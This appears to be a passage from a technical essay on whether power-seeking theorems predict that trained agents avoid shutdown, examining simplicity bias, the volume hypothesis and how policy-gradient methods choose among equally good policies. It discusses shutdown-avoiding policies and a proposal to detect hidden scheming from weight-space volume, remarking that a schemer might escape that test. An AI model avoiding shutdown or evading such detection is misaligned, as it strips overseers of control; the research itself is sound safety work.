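The majorities in the power-seeking theorems can be read as probabilities only if all members of an orbit have equal weight, and a simplicity bias weights them unequally.

About 2.4 × 10^37 Boolean functions of seven inputs output 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 input combinations. Rearranging the outputs turns any one of these functions into any other, so they form a single orbit. The orbit includes "copy the first input" and vast numbers of functions whose outputs have no pattern. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues compared the perceptron's probabilities for functions within two such orbits, those with 64 and 47 outputs equal to 1. The probabilities were unequal, and in some cases the perceptron clearly favoured simpler functions.

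If each extra bit of complexity halves a goal's weight, a goal that favours shutdown and is 20 bits simpler than its swapped partners is about a million times as likely as each of them. Krakovna and Kramar's guarantee is then weak unless the goal has around a million partners. This does not make shutdown likely, since the simplest goals may equally well favour staying on. The likelihood of shutdown therefore depends on which goals are simple for the network, not only on the number of swaps.

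A fully connected network with independent random weights still has some symmetry, because all the inputs play the same role and relabelling them leaves every probability unchanged. But there are only 5,040 ways to relabel seven inputs, compared with about 4 × 10^215 ways to rearrange the outputs of 128 states.

How much of the theorems' symmetry remains depends on how engineers encode the states as inputs to the network. Suppose a one-layer network assigns a number to each end state of the six-state environment, and the agent heads for the state with the highest number. If each end state has its own input, its number is a single random weight, and Shutdown comes out highest in a quarter of untrained networks, as the theorems' count suggests. Engineers might also add an input that is on in A, B and C to show that the agent is still running. If all the weights are drawn from the same normal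 distribution centred on zero, Shutdown then comes out highest in 30 per cent of networks. If the new input has the value 3 instead of 1, the figure is 40 per cent. It approaches a half as the value grows, because Shutdown's rank then depends mostly on whether the new input's weight is positive or negative.

Shared inputs also let training carry over to new situations. Under Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, a robot that has switched itself off in a thousand rooms is still likely to stay on in the next one. A simplicity bias favours "switch off in every room" over the same rule with an exception for one unfamiliar room, so the robot's behaviour in the thousand rooms is evidence that it will switch off in the next one.

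### The missing measurement for policies

Nearly all of these measurements concern classifiers or functions on a grid. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for agents. It would involve drawing random weights for a policy network, recording the network's action in every state of an environment, and comparing how often simple and complex policies occur.

The closest studies do not measure how strongly policy networks favour simple policies. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated large numbers of random policy networks for standard control tasks and recorded their scores. Many scored well without any training, but the researchers did not sort the policies by complexity.

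*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reinforcement learning network designed to favour simple functions. Across 100 random initializations of each design, layer normalization and residual connections made the untrained functions simpler. Designs with a stronger bias towards simplicity also earned higher returns on difficult simulated walking tasks. A standard network performed worse when enlarged from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while the new design kept improving. But the researchers measured simplicity on a two-dimensional grid of numbers, not on the states of an environment. Layer normalization also stabilizes training, which could explain part of the improvement.

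*Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* comes closest to describing a bias in behaviour. An untrained network tends to give similar actions in nearby states, so in a simple continuous environment the agent at first travels in an almost straight line. Its distance from that line grows at most with the square of time, and more slowly for smoother networks. When a wall with a narrow gap divided the space, agents with a fixed random policy often missed the gap.

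That result suggests that untrained policies are smooth in the same sense as untrained classifiers, but it doesn't show whether they tend to keep options open. An agent that moves in a straight line may enter a state it can never leave, or it may miss that state, depending on where the state is and how the agent's position is represented in the network's input.

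## Whether gradient descent lands in solutions in proportion to their volume

Most measurements of simplicity bias come from untrained networks. Training might keep the proportions in which random weights produce the functions that fit the data, or it might change them. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that generalize well mainly because they fill more of the low-loss part of parameter space, where loss is the measure of error that training reduces. If this is right, we could learn a good deal about what training produces from measured volumes. Those volumes still wouldn't justify Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw, because equal volumes of parameters need not correspond to equal numbers of goals.

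### A strong form and a weaker one

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate several versions of the hypothesis. In the strong, Bayesian form, the probability density of ending at a weight setting θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the prior, usually the distribution of initial weights, and L is the loss. Between two settings with the same loss, only the prior matters. Scherlis and Belrose think this form is probably false for real networks.

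On small scales, gradient descent does not land in solutions in proportion to their volume. Suppose the loss curves upwards ten times as sharply in one direction as in another, and gradient descent starts from a round cloud of points. When the cloud has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original width in the shallow direction, it has shrunk to about 0.005 per cent in the steep one. It is then about 8,000 times as long as it is wide, while Bayesian sampling with a broad prior would give a ratio of about three.

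The weaker form compares basins, where a basin is the set of all starting points from which training leads to one low-loss region. The chance of ending in that region is then proportional to the probability that the initial distribution assigns to its basin, wherever in the region training stops.

The two forms can conflict. Suppose a network has a single weight, which starts at a random point between 0 and 10. The loss is low between 2 and 3, where the network follows policy P, and between 7 and 7.1, where it follows policy Q. The loss slopes down towards P's region from every point below 4 and towards Q's region from every point above 4. P's region is ten times as wide as Q's, so under the strong form P has a probability of 91 per cent, but only 40 per cent of starting points lead to it.

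When gradient descent takes very small steps, the starting point determines where training ends, so the weaker form is almost trivially true. We can use it to predict behaviour from the volume of low-loss regions only if large regions also tend to have large basins of attraction.

In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of the data. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this randomness would produce Bayesian samples under three conditions: the noise in the updates would have to be the right size, the same everywhere in parameter space and equally strong in all directions.

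### Guessing and training compared

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the strong form by counting functions. They trained a network a million times on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, starting from different random weights each time. They then recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 new images, and treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible ways to label those images as a separate function.

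They compared the results with a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 per cent under Bayesian sampling. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average error was also similar, at 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian samples.

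The agreement is impressive, but the Bayesian figures rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A million runs also provide little information about functions with probabilities far below one in a million. The new images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two methods would agree in unfamiliar situations.

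Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation in 2022 with a method they called guess-and-check. They drew random weights for a network until a draw fit all the training data, then tested that network on new examples. The guessed networks did about as well as trained ones, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture explains most of generalization and that any preference added by SGD is secondary.

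Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the way Chiang and colleagues had set up training. They repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 trained networks and 2,000 guessed ones. With the original initial weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 per cent for trained networks and 82.8 per cent for guessed ones. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, the average for trained networks rose to 96.3 per cent, while the average for guessed ones hardly changed.

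A network with large weights produces large outputs, so once it classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already tiny. The gradients then almost vanish and learning stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing in these networks, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which answer scores highest.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from guessed networks that already fitted all the training data, and this improved nearly all of them on new images. Extra width helped SGD but not guessing, while extra depth tended to hurt both. In these experiments, networks that generalized as well as the trained ones occupied only a small part of the volume that fitted the data, which is strong evidence that SGD adds its own bias.

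The experiments had to be small, though, because guessing between two labels at random labels all of 16 examples correctly only once in 65,536 tries, and all of 32 once in about four billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples and two classes at a time.

### The preference for a wide margin

The trained networks in these experiments had larger margins, meaning more distance between the training images and the boundary where the network changes its answer. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent on a standard loss converges to the boundary with the largest margin if some linear boundary separates the classes.

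A classifier with two weights shows how gradient descent differs from sampling by volume. The weights and each input can be drawn as arrows from the origin, and the classifier outputs yes when the angle between the two arrows is less than 90°. Suppose there are two training inputs, each one unit from the origin, at 0° and 60°, and the correct output for both is yes. Any weights that point between −30° and 90° classify both correctly.

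Guess-and-check picks a direction evenly from that range. Gradient descent converges to 30°, where the boundary is equally far from both inputs. If we move the second input three times as far from the origin without changing its direction, the same weights still fit, so guess-and-check picks from the same range as before. But the first input alone now limits the margin, so gradient descent converges to 0°.

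The difference can change the output for a new input. At 100°, two thirds of the guessed classifiers output yes both before and after the move, but the trained classifier's output changes from yes to no. The volume of each solution stayed the same, so the change came entirely from the optimizer.

No theorem this simple covers networks in general, and a wide margin is not always an advantage. Still, the example shows that an optimizer can systematically converge to some solutions rather than others with identical training accuracy.

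### More data and different network shapes

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko asked whether SGD's advantage shrinks with more data. Guess-and-check would have taken far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for counting rare configurations.

Each weight in the networks was either −1 or 1. The algorithm moves through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It is more likely to move to combinations it currently estimates to be rare, and each visit to a combination raises its estimate. Once the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show the relative number of settings for each. The longest run took 645 hours.

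The researchers then looked only at weight settings that fitted every training example and found the most common test accuracy among them. A random solution would almost certainly have an accuracy close to this. The table shows the results for their base network, which has about 76,000 weights, on all ten digits.

| Training examples | Typical random solution | SGD | Gradient descent on all the data at once |
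|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The lead was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in all six combinations of three networks and two image sets. In three of the combinations it grew by about a point between 300 and 600 examples, but that is less than the variation between training runs.

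They conclude that the optimizer's preference matters most when data are scarce. This may be right, but the evidence depends on how we measure the difference. Compared with gradient descent on all the data at once, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The experiments also trained on at most 1 per cent of MNIST and used networks with binary weights, which ordinary networks do not have.

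In other experiments, typical solutions generalized better than trained ones. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) trained small networks to separate two interlocking spirals of dots. The trained networks classified 71 to 78 per cent of new dots correctly, depending on their size and training time, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for typical networks with the same training loss.

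Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to house prices, handwritten digits and the properties of polymers. They borrowed a method for simulating molecules, treating each weight as an atom's position and the loss as energy. On every task, typical solutions did better than SGD's or about as well. In a separate test, this advantage shrank as the layers got wider and disappeared at 1,000 units per layer.

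Training found solutions that were worse than the typical one in Zhang's experiments and better than it in Peleg and Hein's. Both results count against the strong form as an exact description of training. But Zhang's and Yang's results also support the idea that solutions which generalize well can take up most of the available volume.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied a simplified problem in which a learner must reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from partial measurements. The table has a simple structure, such as every row being a multiple of a single row. In that case, if the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3, the missing number must be 6.

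The learner builds a table by multiplying several tables of weights. As these get wider, the entries of a randomly guessed product become nearly independent, so three of them give almost no information about the fourth. Guess-and-check then does no better than ignoring the data. As the learner multiplies more tables together, the rows of a random product get closer to being multiples of each other, and guess-and-check approaches perfect accuracy. In the experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth when the networks were linear or used tanh units.

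The width theorem is compatible with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found in wide networks. In the table problem, the inputs have nothing in common, so a wide random network treats each one separately. But images of digits share many pixels, and what a wide network learns from one image carries over to others. The width theorem also assumes a fixed cutoff for how closely a guess must fit, and the depth theorem applies only to linear networks and an especially simple hidden table.

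Solutions can differ even when their test accuracy is the same. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders) equally well and then had to memorize noisy new data. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, fell to about 75 per cent.

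### The volume around one trained network

Neither guessing nor a full count is feasible for large networks, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the local volume of a single trained network. This is the probability that random initial weights would fall in a neighbourhood of that network where all networks behave almost identically.

One way to measure the volume of the region around a solution is to start at the trained weights, move in random directions and record how far each move can go before the network's outputs change by more than a set amount. With n weights, plain volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of these distances. For a network with 31 million weights, making every distance 1 per cent longer would multiply the volume by about 10^134,000.

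A few unusually long directions therefore account for almost all of the volume. A random sample will probably miss them, so the simplest estimate is nearly always far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that common optimizers already store, but they do not know how close the result is to the true value.

They estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about

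1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. That is nearly 12 zeros for each weight. The number shows that nobody could find this model by guessing, but it doesn't show whether training favours large volumes. For that, we need to compare the volumes of different solutions and how often training finds them.

In 2020, Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with networks they had deliberately trained to generalize badly. These "poisoned" networks classify the training data correctly but get a separate set of examples wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned networks occupied much smaller volumes than normally trained networks, which might explain why ordinary training never produces them.

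Scherlis and Belrose found the same for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network had the larger local volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images began to diverge strongly. They could detect the difference without using the poisoned examples, and they hope such estimates will eventually help expose hidden behaviour such as scheming. But the poisoned network had to learn an extra set of wrong answers. A schemer that worked out when to misbehave from knowledge it already had might not need as much extra information, and we can't infer its volume from this experiment.

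Solutions with larger volume can also generalize worse. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any small subset of them. When the loss is measured on only 60 images, the region of low loss around that network has a smaller volume than the region around a network trained on just those 60. Yet the network trained on all the images classifies about 98 per cent of new images correctly, while the one trained on 60 classifies about 68 per cent correctly. The smaller-volume solution is called sharp because small changes to its weights raise the loss quickly.

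On this account, training on 60 images finds a poor solution because poor solutions take up more volume than good ones. More data shrinks that volume until a better solution is the largest one left. Volume could therefore predict which solution training finds even when that solution isn't what developers wanted. The same might be true of the cheese-seeking mouse, if policies that run to the corner fill most of the near-optimal volume until enough training mazes put the cheese elsewhere.

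The pattern held for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In a spiral task and in modular arithmetic, however, training on larger datasets sometimes found solutions with less volume than those found by training on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small solutions, with a large total volume. They may be right, but without an estimate of how many there are, this explanation would let the hypothesis fit almost any measurement of a single solution. All the solutions compared came from some form of gradient descent, so larger ones may exist that nobody has found.

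Volume also depends on how a network represents its function. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that in ReLU networks, we can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number and divide those of the next by the same number without changing any output. Suppose the first layer has 200 weights, the second has 100, and neither has biases. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the plain volume of a neighbourhood by 2^200 ÷ 2^100 = 2^100, although the network computes the same function. Even if we weight volume by the distribution of initial weights, the local volume can differ between weight settings that compute the same function, so we may learn little about the function's total probability from an estimate around one trained network.

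### A test for policies

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* also observes that whether a solution generalizes well depends on where it is tested as well as on the training set. For policies, researchers would therefore have to choose a behaviour in situations that training leaves out, then compare how often guessing and training produce it.

Researchers could test this in the six-state environment by drawing random weights for a small policy network and keeping the networks that go from Junction to A. They would then compare the share of these that shut down at Start with the share among networks trained from Junction. If the strong form is right and both sets of networks have the same initial distribution, the shares should be equal. A clear difference would show that the training method itself favors one behavior at Start, and repeating the experiment with another optimizer would show whether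 that bias is specific to the first.

Both methods would have to meet the same standard of success, because the standard affects how many of the selected controllers shut down. The toy controller stores a number for each end state and, at Start, heads for the state with the highest number. Suppose it draws these numbers from a standard normal distribution and, at Junction, chooses among A, B and C with odds that grow exponentially with their numbers. If we keep all the controllers for which A is the most likely choice, a quarter of them shut down from Start, as before. If we keep only those that choose A at least 99 per cent of the time, about 0.1 per cent shut down from Start, because A's number has to be unusually high and the shutdown state's number rarely exceeds it.

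Policy-gradient training to the 99 per cent standard raises A's number, lowers B's and C's, and leaves Shutdown's unchanged at about 0.1 per cent of the controllers. Comparing these trained controllers with the first, looser group of guesses would wrongly suggest that training itself strongly biases controllers towards staying on.

For networks too large for guess-and-check, the Wang–Landau algorithm could count weight settings by their return in training and their behaviour at Start. Scherlis and Belrose propose the more direct approach of estimating the total probability of the initial weight settings from which training leads to a given behaviour. This total is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, regardless of the volume of the region where training ends.

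Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because an agent collects its own data. If a policy never reaches A, guess-and-check discards it and draws another, but training has to improve that policy using the data it collects. For a language model, reinforcement learning starts from a single point, so the predicted shares would depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the initial distribution around that point.

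## Which of several equally good policies reinforcement learning picks

When several policies earn the same reward, which one reinforcement learning picks can depend on where training starts and how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. Both effects can appear even when the agent makes only a single choice.

### Three actions, two of them equally good

Suppose every episode begins at Junction in the six-state environment and ends after one move. Reaching A or B earns a reward of 1, and reaching C earns 0. The agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and change during training. The expected reward is V = p₁ + p₂, so A and B each have an advantage of 1 − V, and C has an advantage of −V.

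The agent stores a score for each action and chooses with odds that grow exponentially with the scores, a rule known as softmax. Plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on V, which works out as the action's probability times its advantage. The difference between the scores of A and B equals log(p₁/p₂), so

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁(1 − V) − p₂(1 − V) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V).

This rate is 0.08 at the start and stays positive, so A keeps becoming more likely relative to B, although both earn the same reward. The ratio starts at 3 to 1 and reaches about 10 to 1 when the expected reward is 0.99, and about 31 to 1 when it is 0.999. In the limit, the agent always chooses A.

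Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the scores. Here that removes the extra factor of pᵢ, so the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage. Since A and B have the same advantage, the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 1, and the agent ends with probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

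A penalty for moving away from the starting policy has the same effect. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy p and a starting policy q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus β times this divergence. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ e^(rᵢ/β),

where rᵢ is the reward for action i. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation for language models. The exponential factor is the same for A and B, so their ratio is 3 to 1 whatever β is, and C disappears as β shrinks to zero.

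An entropy bonus instead rewards the agent for spreading its choices evenly, by adding τ times the sum of −pᵢ log pᵢ. The same calculation gives pᵢ ∝ e^(rᵢ/τ), which doesn't depend on the starting policy. With τ = 0.1, the agent chooses A and B just under half the time each, and C about twice in 100,000 choices.

The table also includes an agent trained to imitate examples that all choose B. The last column gives the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy.

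| Training method | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, or a vanishing KL penalty | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Vanishing entropy bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Plain softmax policy gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Imitating examples of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

All four policies earn the full reward, so the reward function can't explain why one method ends at a different policy from another.

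### Tasks with many states

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, extended the result for natural policy gradient to tasks with many states. They proved that after training for time t in infinitely small steps, the policy is exactly the one that would be best under a KL penalty of strength 1/t. It therefore converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, with distance weighted more heavily in states where the new policy spends more time. Their proof covers policies that store separate probabilities for every state, and it assumes the agent can reach every state during training. Training that always begins at Junction violates this assumption, because the agent never reaches Start.

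If an agent starts by choosing all actions equally often, the closest optimal policy is the one that maximizes the total entropy of its choices over time, discounted like the reward, just as if training had included a small entropy bonus at every step. When there is only one choice to make, the agent chooses evenly among the optimal actions. Over several steps, it favours optimal actions that leave it more optimal choices later. Suppose an episode lasts two steps, every state offers two actions, and both opening moves, A and B, are optimal. After A, both next actions are optimal, but after B only one is. With γ close to 1, the agent ends up choosing A about twice as often as B.

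Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, had already found a related preference for policies that spread probability more evenly across actions. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic learns to estimate their returns. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky set all the actor's weights to zero at the start, so that every action was equally likely, and used neither an entropy bonus nor forced exploration. The agent learned from one continuous run, with no resets to help it recover from a bad choice.

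With high probability, the policy provably never gets further than ln k + 1/(1 − γ)² in KL divergence from the policy that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state, where k is the number of actions. Every optimal action therefore keeps some probability, but the bound is loose. With three actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101, which would let B's probability fall to about 10⁻⁸⁸ in a single-state problem like the example. The proof also requires rewards and transitions to be linear functions of the features that describe states and actions. The policy favors even choices because it starts with even probabilities, so the result gives little reason to expect the same preference in a language model, whose starting probabilities are very uneven.

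### Why the choice tends to narrow

Developers often train language models on problems where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average, so all correct answers to a problem get the same advantage. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that the more common of two correct answers should pull ahead at a rate proportional to the gap between their probabilities, as in plain policy gradient.

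Sampling makes this worse because even if two correct answers start out equally likely, one will probably come up more often in an early group, and later updates amplify the difference. In a small experiment with three correct outputs and equal starting probabilities, Lochab and her coauthors found that GRPO settled on one of them arbitrarily. An answer that has become rare is seldom sampled, so it is seldom reinforced. With eight samples per problem, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of groups.

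*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing expected return, and describes a KL penalty as only counteracting it. The three-action example suggests that this overstates the objective's role, because natural policy gradient with exact gradients maximizes the same expected reward and keeps both good actions. The objective allows collapse, but whether it happens depends on the algorithm.

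A KL penalty can also fail to preserve the starting proportions if the network can't represent the ideal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers. The starting model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One policy keeps these proportions and is correct 93 per cent of the time. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on one answer. The first policy scores higher when the penalty is strong, but the second scores higher once the penalty's weight, β, falls below about 0.064. If the network could represent only these two policies, weakening the penalty to get more correct answers would produce the second.

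Developers can change which of several equally good policies training favors. Lochab and her coauthors added a penalty for uneven choices among correct answers, which improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on a set of competition problems when a model had 64 attempts at each. Variety also helps when circumstances change. If someone blocked the way to A and neither agent changed its policy, the agent with the even policy would still succeed half the time, while the agent that always chose A would never succeed.

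### Staying close to the starting model

Training by imitation, called supervised fine-tuning, often makes a model lose skills it had before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning does this less. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For the language models, reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on unrelated skills. At similar performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than models trained by imitation.

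The researchers tested what predicts forgetting by training a small network on a task with many equally correct answers. Given a handwritten even digit, the network could answer with any even digit, and likewise for odd ones. For supervised training, the researchers chose particular correct labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks' answers on this task predicted forgetting of an earlier task with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Measures of how much the weights had changed had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the fit for KL divergence was weaker, at 0.71.

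Shenfeld and his coauthors attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Training on the model's own samples can only reinforce answers it already gives, whereas imitation can pull it towards any answer. They compared four methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting model than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers.

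The paper also presents a theorem that policy gradient converges to the closest optimal policy the network can represent. But the proof assumes that each update removes the wrong answers from the current policy and then moves all the way to the network's best match for the result. In the three-action example, one such update would go straight to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Plain policy gradient with small steps ends at A alone, which is more than twice as far from the start. An experiment with the digits also suggests that ordinary training misses the closest solution. The network forgot less under supervised training with labels drawn from the closest fully correct distribution than it did under reinforcement learning.

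The evidence therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than imitation of outside answers does. Shenfeld and his coauthors used small language models, so we don't know whether the result holds for the largest ones. They also tested skills, so we can infer little from their results about how a model would choose between, say, accepting and avoiding shutdown.

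### How far language models move

Reinforcement learning can greatly change a language model's results while changing few of its word choices. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that this training meaningfully changes the probabilities at only a small subset of tokens (words or parts of words), and that the performance gains depend on those tokens. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of models with and without this training, given the same preceding text. On a set of mathematics problems, the differences were largest near the start of the response and fell sharply afterwards. For one 14-billion-parameter model without the training, starting the response with a suitable cue achieved most of what reinforcement learning did.

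Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence is small. Suppose a model begins one in five responses with a word that leads to plan B, and training makes it always begin that way. This adds a divergence of about 1.6 nats at the first word, and none afterwards if the model continues as it would have before training. Nearly everything the trained model does still comes from the starting model, but training has changed which plan it carries out.

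Small changes in probabilities also don't mean that most parameters stay fixed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes fewer parameters than supervised fine-tuning, and that separate runs move them in different directions. Shenfeld and his coauthors traced such sparsity in their own models to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

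The direction in which divergence is measured also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) finds that strengthening the usual KL penalty greatly reduces the trained model's divergence from the starting model, but that divergence in the other direction stays disproportionately large because the trained model drops some of the starting model's ways of answering. In the three-action example, giving up B entirely in favour of A produces a divergence of only 0.51 in the usual direction, while divergence in the other direction grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. A developer who measures only in the usual direction could therefore miss the loss of an alternative.

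### When actions share weights

So far each action in the example has had its own score, but in a neural network the same weights affect many actions. Suppose one weight controls all three scores, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to A's score, 2 to B's and nothing to C's. The agent starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, as before. Raising the weight always increases the expected reward, so training keeps raising it. A starts three times as likely as B, but the two become equally likely when the expected reward reaches about 0.95, and after that B is more likely. This network can approach the full reward only by choosing B almost always.

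With more complicated features, policy gradient may never make the best output likely, even though some setting of the parameters would. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that this happens for some starting policies and features.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on mathematical text that included worked solutions in several recognizable formats, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The models quickly settled on one format. A model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in one code format and 28 per cent in another, but the second took over during reinforcement learning. The reward would explain this shift if the second format was more accurate.

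The researchers then doubled the amount of the first format in the original training data. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, and the second was still more accurate, but reinforcement learning now selected the first and the model ended with lower accuracy. In another comparison, a model with a billion parameters came to favour solutions in ordinary language, although it had initially written them least often. The selected format therefore depended on the original data and the size of the model, but the initial frequencies of the formats were not enough to predict it. A stronger KL penalty preserved some solutions in another format at about the same accuracy.

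### The starting model as a prior

The formula qᵢ e^(rᵢ/β) has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of the likelihood. If the reward is 0 or 1, then as β approaches zero the formula gives the starting policy's distribution over successful answers. For the three-action agent, the probability of A given success is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A language model assigns probabilities to whole responses, so its prior covers entire courses of behaviour.

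No symmetric distribution over rewards can represent this prior. Swapping the rewards of A and B leaves the training reward unchanged, because both are 1. If a distribution over goals is also symmetric between A and B, it must make the trained agent equally likely to go to either. But if the starting probabilities are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B instead, natural policy gradient ends at 0.25 and 0.75, even though the environment, the training reward and the compatible goals are unchanged. A distribution could make goals that favour A three times as likely as goals that favour B, but it would no longer be symmetric, and the ratio would come from the starting model.

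The starting policy can even be written as part of the reward, because a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus of the same strength plus an extra reward of β log qᵢ for each action. In the example, these extra rewards are −0.51β for A and −1.61β for each of the others. They come from the starting policy's action probabilities, so permuting them would describe a different starting policy.

This is a bigger problem for arguments that count the goals training leaves open than for Turner and Tadepalli's argument, which permutes the training reward itself. If only one of the three actions earns a reward, policy gradient with exact updates converges to that action, whichever it is, as long as the starting policy sometimes tries it. The starting model then affects how fast the policy learns but not which action it ends up choosing.

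The prior matters most where training gives no reward. Suppose an agent stores separate probabilities for each state and begins with a 90 per cent chance of shutting down at Start. Training from Junction never changes that probability, whereas choosing uniformly among the compatible goals would make it 25 per cent. In a language model, training from Junction could still change it because states share weights. Shenfeld and his coauthors found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, much less than supervised fine-tuning did. This suggests that many of the starting model's habits survive, although similar representations do not guarantee similar choices.

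### Whether long training removes the dependence

A model that explores widely for long enough will lose the habits it started with if the reward distinguishes between the options even slightly. Suppose B earns 1.01 and A still earns 1. Under natural policy gradient, the ratio of A to B at time t is 3e^(−0.01t). By t = 10, C has almost vanished and the agent is earning nearly all the available reward, but it still prefers A. B overtakes A only at about t = 110, and the probability of choosing B reaches 99 per cent at about t = 570.

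Plain policy gradient may take far longer. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0, and the agent starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.17, 0.73 and 0.10. The first updates raise the expected reward but make the best action less likely, because the second-best action is so common that its score grows faster. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training drives that answer's probability close to zero before it recovers. The number of steps needed grows exponentially as the allowed shortfall in reward shrinks. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because the penalty must be weak for the model to get close to the best reward.

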